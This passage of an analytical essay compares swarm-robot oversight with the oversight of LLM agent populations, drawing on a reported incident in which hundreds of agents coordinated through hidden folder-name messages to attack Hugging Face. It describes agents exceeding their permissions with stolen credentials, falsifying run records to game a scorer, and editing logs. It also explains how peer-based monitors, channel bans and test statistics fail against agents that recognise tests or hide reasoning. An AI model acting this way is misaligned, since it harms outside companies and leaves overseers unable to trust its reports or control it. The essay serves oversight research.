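The July board was somewhere between these conditions. Any agent could post under another's name until 13 July, when some agents began to sign their posts. But a post looked the same to everyone who read it, which is closer to LeBlanc and Koutsoukos' requirement. We can therefore apply both limits.

For the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues followed, the stricter limit allows 177 faulty members and the simple majority allows 266. More than 90% of the agents, at least 480, joined the attack. The test's instructions prohibited it, so an overseer would count all of them as faulty.

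The count of 480 has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and its instructions covered anything that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. Some agents may also have joined only briefly, so 480 may never have been at work at once. But these problems would matter only if they brought the number down to 177, which would require nearly two-thirds of the 480 to be mistakes.

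The share had also been within both limits early on 11 July, when some 20% of the 533, or about 107 agents, were taking part. A safeguard built to withstand 177 faulty members would have looked adequate that morning, but by the afternoon there were far more than it could handle. In the formula, f is a fixed maximum. An engineer can estimate that maximum for robots with worn motors from past failures, but the overseer of the July agents had no such record, and one discovery more than quadrupled the number taking part.

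### When the healthy member is the odd one out

A safety method usually stops protecting people once conditions exceed its limits. A method that defines normal behavior by what the majority does is worse, because it flags the sound agents once most agents are faulty. At most 53 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and an outlier detector would have flagged those agents instead of the attackers.

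Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that worked out that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had used it to upload malicious datasets. It judged this to be malicious activity and refused to take part at all. Nobody has run a swarm's fault detector on the July transcripts, but this agent was in the same position as the healthy robots that hadn't joined the flock. If the overseer's software had automatically isolated rare behaviour, it could have cut off the one agent known to have refused and left the attackers running. By contrast, one reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the investigation asked for the agent's name, so that virtuous agents would be honoured and remembered.

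At least one agent judged its own conduct by what the majority did. It acknowledged in its reasoning that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Each additional agent that joins in for this reason makes all of them harder to catch by peer comparison.

The theory of Byzantine faults also addresses a different problem from the overseer's. It deals with whether the healthy members can agree despite liars, though a group can agree to break into a company without any member lying to the others. The July agents deceived outsiders, but there is little sign that they were trying to mislead one another about the attack. They shared what they found, and hundreds of them settled on the same plan.

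### Refusals, a veto and no reports

If most agents join in something forbidden, an overseer might still hope that a few will object or tell someone. In July there was a little objection, but no agent told anyone.

The best example of an objection is the veto that stopped one agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset. Agents had taken over a computing environment that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, which gave them access to email credentials. The objector thought the email would probably be unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access).

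So one member with its own standard can stop a plan even when most of the group is misbehaving, though it helped that the agent with the email plan had asked the board first. The standard was odd, because the objector also advised getting the data through Hugging Face directly. The objector signed itself 38148C. Apart from the capital letter, that is the name of the agent that found the stolen credentials and the first way into the company's servers. If they are the same agent, the group's most effective objector also did more than almost any other member to make the attack possible.

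A third agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It held back because of the ethical risk, but went on investigating and kept using stolen credentials. These are all single cases that an AI assistant picked from very long transcripts, so they show that such restraint occurred but not how often.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn people about cheating or hacking, or considered it. The search returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine, less than half a percent of the transcripts, and none of those agents ended up warning people. According to the AI assistant that analysed these cases, some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. One agent noticed a private key in some logs and called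 for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board, where its readers were the other agents.

An overseer should therefore not count on agents to report one another unprompted. These agents apparently saw no obvious way to report, so it is still unclear whether they would use a reporting tool if they had one. Even a rare report could be valuable. If each of the 533 agents had a 0.5% chance of reporting the attack, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one report would be about 93%. However, the overseer can't assume that copies of one model would decide independently.

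### Whether the shared model made them act alike

The shared base model is one obvious possible explanation for the near-unanimity, but the agents had other things in common: many had impossible tasks, they read the same posts, and they held the same mistaken belief about the scorer. Any of these could have pushed agents with quite different base models in the same direction.

The incident did involve two models, and rough figures suggest that around 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with around 60% of the research model's. This could mean that Sol's agents were less inclined to join, but they may also have started at different times or had smaller budgets. Both models came from OpenAI, so even a reliable difference between them wouldn't show what another developer's model would do.

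A proper test would give the same tasks and the same board to a group of copies and a group with mixed base models, then compare the share of each group that joined. Nobody has published such a test, so an overseer who mixes models to ensure there is always a healthy majority is guessing that this will work.

### Comparing agents with an outside standard

The obvious fix is to compare each agent's behaviour with how it should behave, rather than with how the others behave. Millard, Timmis and Winfield proposed a way to do this in robot swarms. Each robot would carry a simulator, use it to predict what a healthy neighbour would do next, and compare the prediction with what the neighbour does. If a fault made 15 of 20 robots drive in circles, this method would flag those 15.

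Tarapore and colleagues object that the method requires someone to know the correct behaviour in detail before the swarm starts work, and that it fails if the correct behaviour changes as the robots adapt. The objection is stronger for LLM agents, because people use them for tasks whose steps nobody has written down in advance. An overseer can't, for example, simulate the correct way to fix a bug and flag every departure from it.

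But she can set limits without describing everything that is allowed. The July test already had a suitable limit, and the agents understood it. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A program that checked agents' actions against that sentence would have flagged an attacker whether it was alone or one of 700, and would not have flagged the agent that refused.

Putting the check in the right place takes some work. The July agents had permission to use the package store and used it to reach the internet. Later they sent much of their traffic through the hijacked Modal environment. A program that only compared the first machine an agent contacted with a list of approved machines would have seen the package store and found no violation. To enforce the limit, the overseer would have had to inspect what passed through the store.

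False alarms are another problem. If 1,200 agents each take 1,000 actions and the checker wrongly flags one permitted action in a thousand, it will produce about 1,200 false alarms that somebody has to deal with. Peer comparison avoids many of these because it adapts when the whole group moves to a new legitimate task, whereas a fixed rule will flag every agent until a person updates it. A rule also covers only what its author thought of, so one that banned breaking into other companies' servers might have allowed the email.

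Peer comparison can still help if the overseer chooses the peers more carefully. A robot's peers are the robots within about a metre of it, and an agent on the board likewise saw mostly other agents on the board. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. If there were 20,000 in all, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of them, so attacking Hugging Face was rare in the whole population. An overseer could also keep some agents out of contact with the rest as a comparison group. This would reveal behaviour that spreads from agent to agent, but not a fault that every copy has from the start.

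The overseer can also keep an ordinary outlier detector but have it refer outliers to a person instead of cutting them off automatically. Automatic cutoff is dangerous when the majority may be at fault, but if a person reviews the case first, it doesn't matter which side is wrong. On the afternoon of 11 July, such a detector would have picked out about 50 of the 533 agents as behaving differently from the rest. Most of them may have been busy with their own tasks, but if the agent that refused was among them, the overseer would have learned from its written reasoning what the others were doing.

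## What agents can pass on in open-ended language

Robots in a swarm usually exchange very little information, which helps make the swarm predictable. The third oversight lesson, that limiting the signals limits the group, depends on this. LLM agents communicate in language and can send one another a plan, a program or a proposal for a new way to communicate, so an overseer can't list in advance everything they might pass on.

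### A hundred robots choosing between two sites

A swarm robot might broadcast which of two options it prefers, or the direction of a target. The preference takes one bit, and a bearing to the nearest degree takes nine, since it has 360 possible values. The designer chooses these signals and writes the code that responds to them, so she can work out the effect of every possible message.

Robots that exchange very little information can still make a collective decision. *Collective Decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016) describes a swarm that picks the better of two sites. Kilobots are cheap robots a few centimetres wide that send infrared messages to others close by. Each robot assesses the site it favours, then advertises it to its neighbours, for longer if the site is good. It then adopts whichever site most of its neighbours are advertising and repeats the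 process.

Suppose one site is twice as good as the other and equal numbers of robots start advertising each. Supporters of the better site advertise for twice as long, so two-thirds of the messages favour it. A robot that copies one message at random picks the better site 67% of the time. A robot that follows the majority of three messages picks it 74% of the time, and with five messages this rises to 79%. After several rounds the swarm tends to agree, although no robot has compared the two sites.

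The majority rule can also lead the swarm to choose the worse site. If fewer than a third of the advertising robots happen to support the better site, most messages will favour the worse one, even though each robot advertises it for less time, and the whole swarm will tend to settle on it. When robots listen to more neighbours, the rule more strongly favours whichever site has the most messages. Valentini and colleagues found that the number of neighbours was the main factor in the trade-off between a fast decision and an accurate one.

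We can do these calculations because there are only two messages and one rule for responding to them. The swarm may choose the wrong site, but it can't choose a third one or decide to do something else.

### Language models limited to a single letter

An overseer might try to get the same protection by restricting LLM agents to equally narrow signals. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) came close to testing this with a naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

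Groups of 24 agents converged on one letter even when they had ten to choose from. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, while Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement in about the same number of rounds.

The letter they agreed on was harder to predict. In one set of tests, agents could choose only Q or M. An agent running on Llama-3.1-70B, with no past games to remember, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. It chose M 48.7% of the time in its second game and 56.3% in its third, and groups of these agents went on to settle on M more often than on Q.

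The preference came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. After two failures, however, agents favored M. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This made M slightly more common, so agents that played it succeeded more often, and success made them keep it.

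Someone who tested these agents one at a time before their first game would have found no bias and wrongly expected groups to choose each letter equally often. The designer of the Kilobots could rule out such a surprise because she wrote the response to each message. Limiting signals therefore works only if the response to each one is also known. A filter can restrict agents to a short list of messages, but a language model's responses have to be measured, and Ashery and colleagues argue that this means testing groups as well as individuals.

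They also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one of the letters, then added a "committed minority" that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from groups of 48, so it amounts to one agent. Groups running on Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

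The difference between the two extremes may not come only from the models, because the model with the 2% result also played in larger groups and had a shorter memory. Still, the range is wide enough to rule out a general safety threshold. Experiments with people have pointed to a critical minority of about 25%, and an overseer who relied on that figure would have greatly underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for another.

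These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The game was also artificial, because the researchers prompted each model to predict a player's next move and then treated the prediction as the agent's own move. The conventions were letters of the alphabet with no meaning attached, whereas real agents usually have reasons to prefer one convention over another.

### From letters to plans and programs

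The July agents could pass on far more than a single letter. One surviving fragment of a file on their message board is a folder name about 200 characters long. If each character can be any of 64 symbols, there are about 10^361 possible names of that length, too many for an engineer to check how each one affects the group.

Much of what the agents exchanged was software. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files in the full record of the board and decoded 4,489 of them. Most were compressed archives, and about 400 of the rest were Python or JavaScript programs. A program can give the receiving agent a new ability, which a bearing can't do for a robot.

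Agents could also ask for exactly what they needed. One agent, working on a flaw in an image decoder, asked another to share a break-in method it had mentioned. The second replied that its method was for a different decoder, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the exact software version and some test results. At least 24,778 of the roughly 63,000 messages up to 13 July, or about two in five, were addressed to a particular agent or replied to one. The true share is probably higher because the search rule was strict.

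An argument could change another agent's plans even if it was wrong. One agent used the interval between two waves of restarts in the agents' environments to predict when the next would come. It warned others, including the agent preparing the most successful experiment on the scorer, and persuaded them to hurry, but no restarts came at the predicted time. Promises could also change what an agent did. One agent wanted to delay a risky test but went ahead after a reminder that it had committed itself.

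### Rules the agents made for themselves

Language also let agents discuss how to communicate. The board's founder started its first request with "zz", and the other agents did the same. The tool they used to read the folder names listed them in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages appeared first. Wijk and colleagues think the founder may have got the idea from an unrelated entry in the store called "zzhacked". Agents soon had standard ways of giving their name, the message type and where to reply.

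Mailboxes took longer to catch on. At 21:13 UTC on 9 July, an agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent, 23619E, had the same idea while struggling with the huge list of top-level messages, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. It wrote in its reasoning that this wasn't the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one. A few minutes later it wanted to reply to another agent, found that the recipient had no mailbox, and posted its message the old way.

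23619E received a message from that agent after another five hours. About three hours later, another agent found a seven-minute-old mailbox and copied the idea. The copy eventually held 124 entries, and about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

In the naming game, two agents that pick different letters lose points, so a new letter benefits its users only after enough players have adopted it. An agent with a mailbox, by contrast, needed only one correspondent to benefit and could go on reading the main board. A useful practice of this kind can therefore spread from a single example, and an overseer cannot use a critical minority measured in a naming game to predict when it will spread widely.

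Agents also created rules for sharing equipment. They could claim ownership of a file or project, ask others to hold off, and veto a proposal. No one enforced these rules, yet agents often followed them. For example, the teammate that restored a silent owner's file first considered whether breaking the rule of one writer per file would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier emergency and decided to wait the same amount of time.

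The veto rule set no minimum time for objections. The agent that waited about 40 seconds before taking a risky step followed the rule as written but gave the others no real chance to respond.

Agents could also mistake the absence of a rule for permission. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service reasoned that no holds were in force and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face, so it was free to see what they gave access to. The agents had no authority to grant such permission. That agents follow each other's rules and vetoes is not evidence that they respect their overseer's.

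The last and most sophisticated convention was signing messages digitally. At around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent apologised for accidentally posting under another agent's name and setting off an unwanted action. About half an hour later, an important coordinator published a public key, a number that lets anyone check that a signature was made by the holder of a matching secret number. By 09:51, 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages.

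A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but the agents couldn't verify that claim. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Even so, the agents had themselves added the kind of safeguard that engineers add to a group whose members might lie. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and began signing messages too, so the practice outlasted the first group.

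### Why a list of permitted channels gives weak protection

A swarm engineer can often limit communication by choosing the robots' radio. For LLM agents, the equivalent would be a list of approved channels and a ban on all others. OpenAI had something like this. It intended its agents to stay isolated in most training and evaluation settings, and in some of the others it enabled features that let a model delegate work to other agents and let those agents communicate.

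The agents communicated through a channel nobody had listed. In May they had left notes in files in the package store. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the types of request agents could make. By 8 July, agents were writing in folder names instead.

The restrictions were a response to agents breaking into the store, so they weren't a fair test of a ban on messages. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the importance of the message board. A team trying to stop the messages might have thought of folder names, but it would also have had to think of the other places that Wijk and colleagues found. Agents wrote in the descriptive fields attached to stored items, and requested web pages with made-up names so that the store would record them. They also shared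 files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. When OpenAI finally shut down the board on 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

Shared storage can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Shared text can even instruct agents to pass it on, so a harmful message could spread through a population without further help from whoever wrote it.

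An overseer therefore does better to ask what one agent can change that another can observe. Anything that fits this description could serve as a channel, whatever its official purpose. Even a package store that agents can only download from could be a channel if they can see one another's downloads. With 1,024 packages to choose from, each download could carry ten bits, so a message of 200 characters drawn from 64 symbols would take 120 downloads. The agents would first have to agree on a code, and the unusual pattern of downloads might expose them. Letting each agent see only its own activity would close this channel.

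When agents need to share information, the overseer can restrict what they write. The software company whose agents stopped running a billing test could replace its free-text notes file with a form. An agent would enter the name of a test, pick "working", "broken" or "under review" from a list, and set an expiry date. The form wouldn't prevent this mistake, since the billing agent could still wrongly mark the test as broken and the package agent could still skip it, but it would give the company a short list of skipped tests to check. However, an agent could no longer leave a useful explanation if the form had no box for it.

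### What an overseer gains by reading the messages

The overseer can also learn from a message in open-ended language what an agent intends to do and why, sometimes well before it acts. Robot signals rarely reveal this. If she intercepts a Kilobot's message, she learns which site the robot favours at that moment, and she would learn more by counting how many robots in the swarm favour each site.

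At about 08:00 on 9 July, the board's founder asked the other agents for Hugging Face login credentials. Another agent then posted working credentials, and almost 45 hours after the founder's request, agents developed their first successful attack on the site's servers. Someone reading the messages would have had two clear warnings that a message count would not have shown.

Early on, when the board had only about 2,000 messages, the overseer could have read them all in under six hours, at ten seconds each. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages posted by the end of 13 July would have taken about 175 hours, so by then the overseer would have needed a program to do most of the reading.

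The writing was another obstacle. Agents packed their messages into strings of abbreviations, task numbers and invented terms, partly because a folder name leaves little space. The founder's first request contained little more than a word for help, the name of its task, "no consumer" and "seek idea". "No consumer" meant that nothing used the flaw's output, which was why the founder thought its task was impossible. Even with the agents' transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could not work out some phrases, such as one agent's request that another find a way to "bind forge" to a certain effect.

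Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, so they already shared the missing context. If so, people watching a population can find messages obscure that every agent in it understands, even when no agent is trying to hide anything. An overseer could use another copy to interpret the messages, but that copy may share the agents' blind spots.

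About 87% of the entries on the board were fragments of files rather than sentences, and a reader has to reassemble and decode these before she can tell what they contain. The investigators did this for about three-quarters of the files they identified, but ran or inspected far fewer. They recognised only 28 files as encrypted by a common tool, so deliberate secrecy was probably a minor obstacle on the board. An overseer can't count on this in future, because these agents knew how to encrypt files. One workload encrypted a stolen archive before uploading it to a public dataset.

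Context made the messages easier to interpret. The investigators had a language model pick out the most important messages each agent wrote or read from the transcripts and summarise what they meant in context. Another model then sorted the messages by project. It still had trouble distinguishing attempts to alter run records from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories. Someone studying the agents' methods would want to keep them separate, but evidence of either would be enough for an overseer deciding whether to stop the test.

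## Testing and monitoring agents that reason about the checks

Many of the messages on the July board were about how OpenAI would check the agents' work. A swarm robot can't think about how it will be checked, so its engineers can trust repeated trials, as the fifth oversight lesson advises. But an LLM agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

### How engineers verify a swarm

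Engineers check a swarm in simulation, in repeated trials with real robots, and with a mathematical technique called probabilistic model checking. In simulation, they can count failures over thousands of runs from different starting positions. The count is only as accurate as the simulated physics, so they also test real robots. Physical trials are slow, so engineers run few of them. Bjerknes and Winfield, for example, ran ten trials of each condition in their experiments with broken e-pucks.

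In probabilistic model checking, an engineer describes each robot as a set of states, gives a probability for each move between them, and writes the swarm's requirement in a formal language. A program then calculates how likely the swarm is to meet the requirement, taking into account every possible sequence of moves. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 30% chance of finding a parcel in each minute of searching, and it must find one within ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.95. The probability is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the robot passes. A real swarm has too many states to work through by hand, but the program's answer is also exact, without the sampling error of a limited number of trials.

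Luckcuck and colleagues list several swarms that researchers have analysed with formal methods. One group used PRISM, a model-checking program, on foraging robots. Another modelled both the individual robot and the whole swarm in a foraging task where three robots have to carry each object. Researchers working on a swarm that navigates together estimated the probabilities of its moves and validated them in simulation.

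Model checking still depends on observation, because the engineer gets the probabilities for the calculation from watching robots or simulating them. If the robots behaved differently when nobody was watching, those probabilities would be wrong, and an exact calculation from them would give the wrong answer.

Robots behave differently outside the laboratory. A wheel that grips a laboratory floor may slip on wet concrete. The floor causes that difference, and an e-puck has no sensor that can detect whether it's in an experiment, so the engineer can bring wet concrete into the laboratory and repeat the trial.

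### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

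p ≈ 3/n

If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is rough for as few as ten trials, where the exact equation gives a limit of about 26% if none fail.

Now suppose an LLM agent breaks a rule in 5% of its real tasks. It recognises a test with probability 0.9, and always behaves well when it does. It can fail only in the tenth of tests it doesn't recognise, so its failure rate in tests is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. The chance of 300 clean trials is then 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. An overseer who applies the rule of three to this result will put the failure rate below 1% when it is really 5%. If the agent couldn't recognise tests, 300 clean trials would occur about once in five million attempts.

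The error grows quickly as the probability that an agent recognizes a test approaches 1. The table is based on a 5% failure rate in real use, except for the last column, which gives the number of failure-free trials needed to establish that the real rate is below 1%.

| Chance of recognising a test | Failure rate in tests | Chance that 300 trials are clean | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
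| 0 | 5% | 0.00002% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.05% | 600 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 22% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 86% | 30,000 |

An overseer can use the last column only if she knows how often the agent recognises a test. If she doesn't, running more trials of the same kind makes her more confident in a wrong estimate. At a recognition rate of 0.9, 3,000 trials would produce about 15 failures, and she would estimate a failure rate between 0.3% and 0.8%. An agent that failed in 0.5% of all its tasks, tested or not, would give her the same results. To tell the two agents apart, she needs evidence from real use or from tests that are harder to recognise.

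The calculation also assumes that recognition varies independently from trial to trial. Copies of one base model are likely to notice the same giveaway in the same test setup, so an overseer gains more from building a new setup than from rerunning an old one. If a setup has a 90% chance of containing a giveaway that every copy notices, 300 trials in that setup have about a 90% chance of all coming out clean. If the overseer instead runs ten trials in each of 30 unrelated setups, that chance falls to about 29%.

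### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The levels aren't comparable because the tests differed.

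Outside researchers can't always make this measurement. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gives results for only some of the models it covers, because the researchers often had no access to a model's reasoning or saw only summaries of it.

Counting remarks about being tested also misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An overseer who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

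These figures also suggest that the 0.9 in the example was too high for Opus 4.6. If that model recognised 45.5% of tests while it was taking them, and behaved well in all of them, its measured failure rate would still be more than half its real one. A real rate of 5% would then almost certainly produce some failures in 300 trials.

A high recognition rate means little if a model also mistakes most real tasks for tests. Li and colleagues therefore gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about its origin, selected to bring out that model's ability to tell tests from real use. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

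The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. All three companies have released stronger models since, so these scores may understate what current ones can do.

If an agent sometimes mistakes real use for a test, the gap between its failure rates in tests and in real use is smaller. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time when it thinks a task is real, and never otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of tests but also mistakes 30% of real tasks for tests, it fails 0.5% of the time in tests and 3.5% of the time in real use. The tests then understate its real failure rate by a factor of seven, instead of the factor of ten they would if it never mistook a real task for a test.

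Asking a model about tests may also suggest the idea to it, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. They found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

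This is a problem for a promising method of making tests more realistic, in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues removed and regenerated up to nine messages, but the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11% of the variation.

Researchers could also look in the network's internal activity for evidence that the model has recognised a test. They can't easily tell whether such a method works, because they don't know which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this by training an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods to the network's activity before the sign appeared, but none reliably predicted it.

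The sign is an imperfect label, though. Without extra instructions, the trained model added it to 91% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and to 8% of its answers in real conversations. On two tests of how agents behave, the figure was about 1% or less. The experiment therefore covers exam questions much better than it covers the tests that matter most to people overseeing agents.

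### Whether recognition changes what a model does

The agent in the example behaved well every time it recognised a test. Real models seem less consistent, and the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review differ on how much recognition matters. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. Other researchers strengthened or weakened the signs of recognition inside several networks and found that the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction. In a 2026 experiment, editing the reasoning of openly available models had at most small effects on their answers.

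Suppose an agent still recognises 90% of tests, but recognition prevents a failure only half of the time. A real failure rate of 5% then appears as 2.75% in testing, and a set of 300 trials has no failures only about once in 4,300 sets. An overseer therefore needs to know both how often the agent recognises a test and how much recognition changes its behaviour.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may do something harmful in a test because it expects no real consequences. The July agents knew they were in a test but still attacked a real company. Knowing about the test led them to work out what the scorer would look for and how to satisfy it.

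OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming", after tabletop players who choose moves using knowledge from outside the game. The term covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. It is broader than evaluation awareness because an agent can also reason about who will read its logs in real use. To predict such an agent's behaviour, an overseer has to ask which checks the agent expects, including any that don't exist.

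### The records that the July agents altered

The July agents' mistaken belief about the scorer gave them a reason to alter the records of their own runs. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in doing this. The true share is probably higher, because the program that sorted the transcripts applied the criterion narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

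Fewer agents succeeded. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded output of a command differs from what the command would have produced. The alterations the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Agents were checking whether an alteration would work, and in one case the record shows a test word in place of the real output.

In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering records was always about the automated scorer, never a person. The agents also didn't alter their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it. So anyone reading the transcripts could find an agent's plan to falsify its record a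 few lines away from the falsified part.

Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, though usually only to remove whatever blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about evading people, and only weakly when they did. In the clearest examples, agents described malicious changes to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. Another agent wondered whether to keep a method off the board, apparently because wider use might lead someone to fix the weakness.

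The agents weren't mainly trying to fool people, which is somewhat reassuring. But an incident investigator relies on the same records as an automated scorer, so a false entry can mislead her even if it wasn't meant for her. In July, the agents' unfinished techniques probably protected the investigators more than the agents' motives did.

The investigators may also have missed better-hidden alterations, since a perfect one would leave no trace in the transcript. They argue that if agents had made alterations that good, some transcripts would contain attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. That is a sensible argument about these agents, but one search missed an alteration by the board's founder, and an earlier search for deception missed the altered outputs entirely. The investigators discovered those outputs only on their third visit.

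There is evidence that other agents have tried to conceal their actions. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documents 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The evidence that agents evaded people in July is weak, but that finding covers only one incident, so an overseer shouldn't expect the same of every population.

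Many of the July agents edited or deleted log files inside their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The agents often realised this, and some edited the files anyway in case it helped. An overseer can similarly keep at least one record that agents cannot write to, such as a list of their network connections kept outside their machines, and compare it with the transcripts.

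### Reading an agent's reasoning in real use

Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem with tests, because the overseer observes the behaviour she wants to know about. For LLM agents, much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, which may be becoming less informative. The Stack reported that when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, in September 2026, it acknowledged in its documentation a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour its chain of thought contains. OpenAI measured it both under ordinary conditions and when it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

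OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and doesn't show that Astra would try without being asked. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests.

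It is hard to know how reassuring that last result is. Suppose a company's agents break rules 100 times a month and its monitor catches 90 of those violations. The company then switches to a model whose reasoning reveals less, and the monitor catches only 60 out of 100. Reported violations fall by a third, so the new agents look better behaved even though they break rules just as often. OpenAI's comparison would avoid this problem if its tests judged the models by their actions, though a model that recognises such tests might still behave better in them than elsewhere.

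Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. They worried more that other developers would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

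### When the overseer runs on the agents' model

A person can't read the reasoning of a thousand agents, so other models do most of the monitoring. In the July investigation, assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of the agents under investigation had also run on Sol. Wijk and colleagues note that Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to collude with those agents. They did not catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have.

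Such an overseer can go wrong without lying. The investigators had a second assistant review the report that had glossed over a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code. The second assistant replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. It added that, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved too. The approval on the message board came from fellow intruders, and a human investigator would be unlikely to accept that as an excuse.

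Any language model might adopt the point of view of a long text it has just read, so the shared model may not be the cause. But there is some evidence that similarity matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

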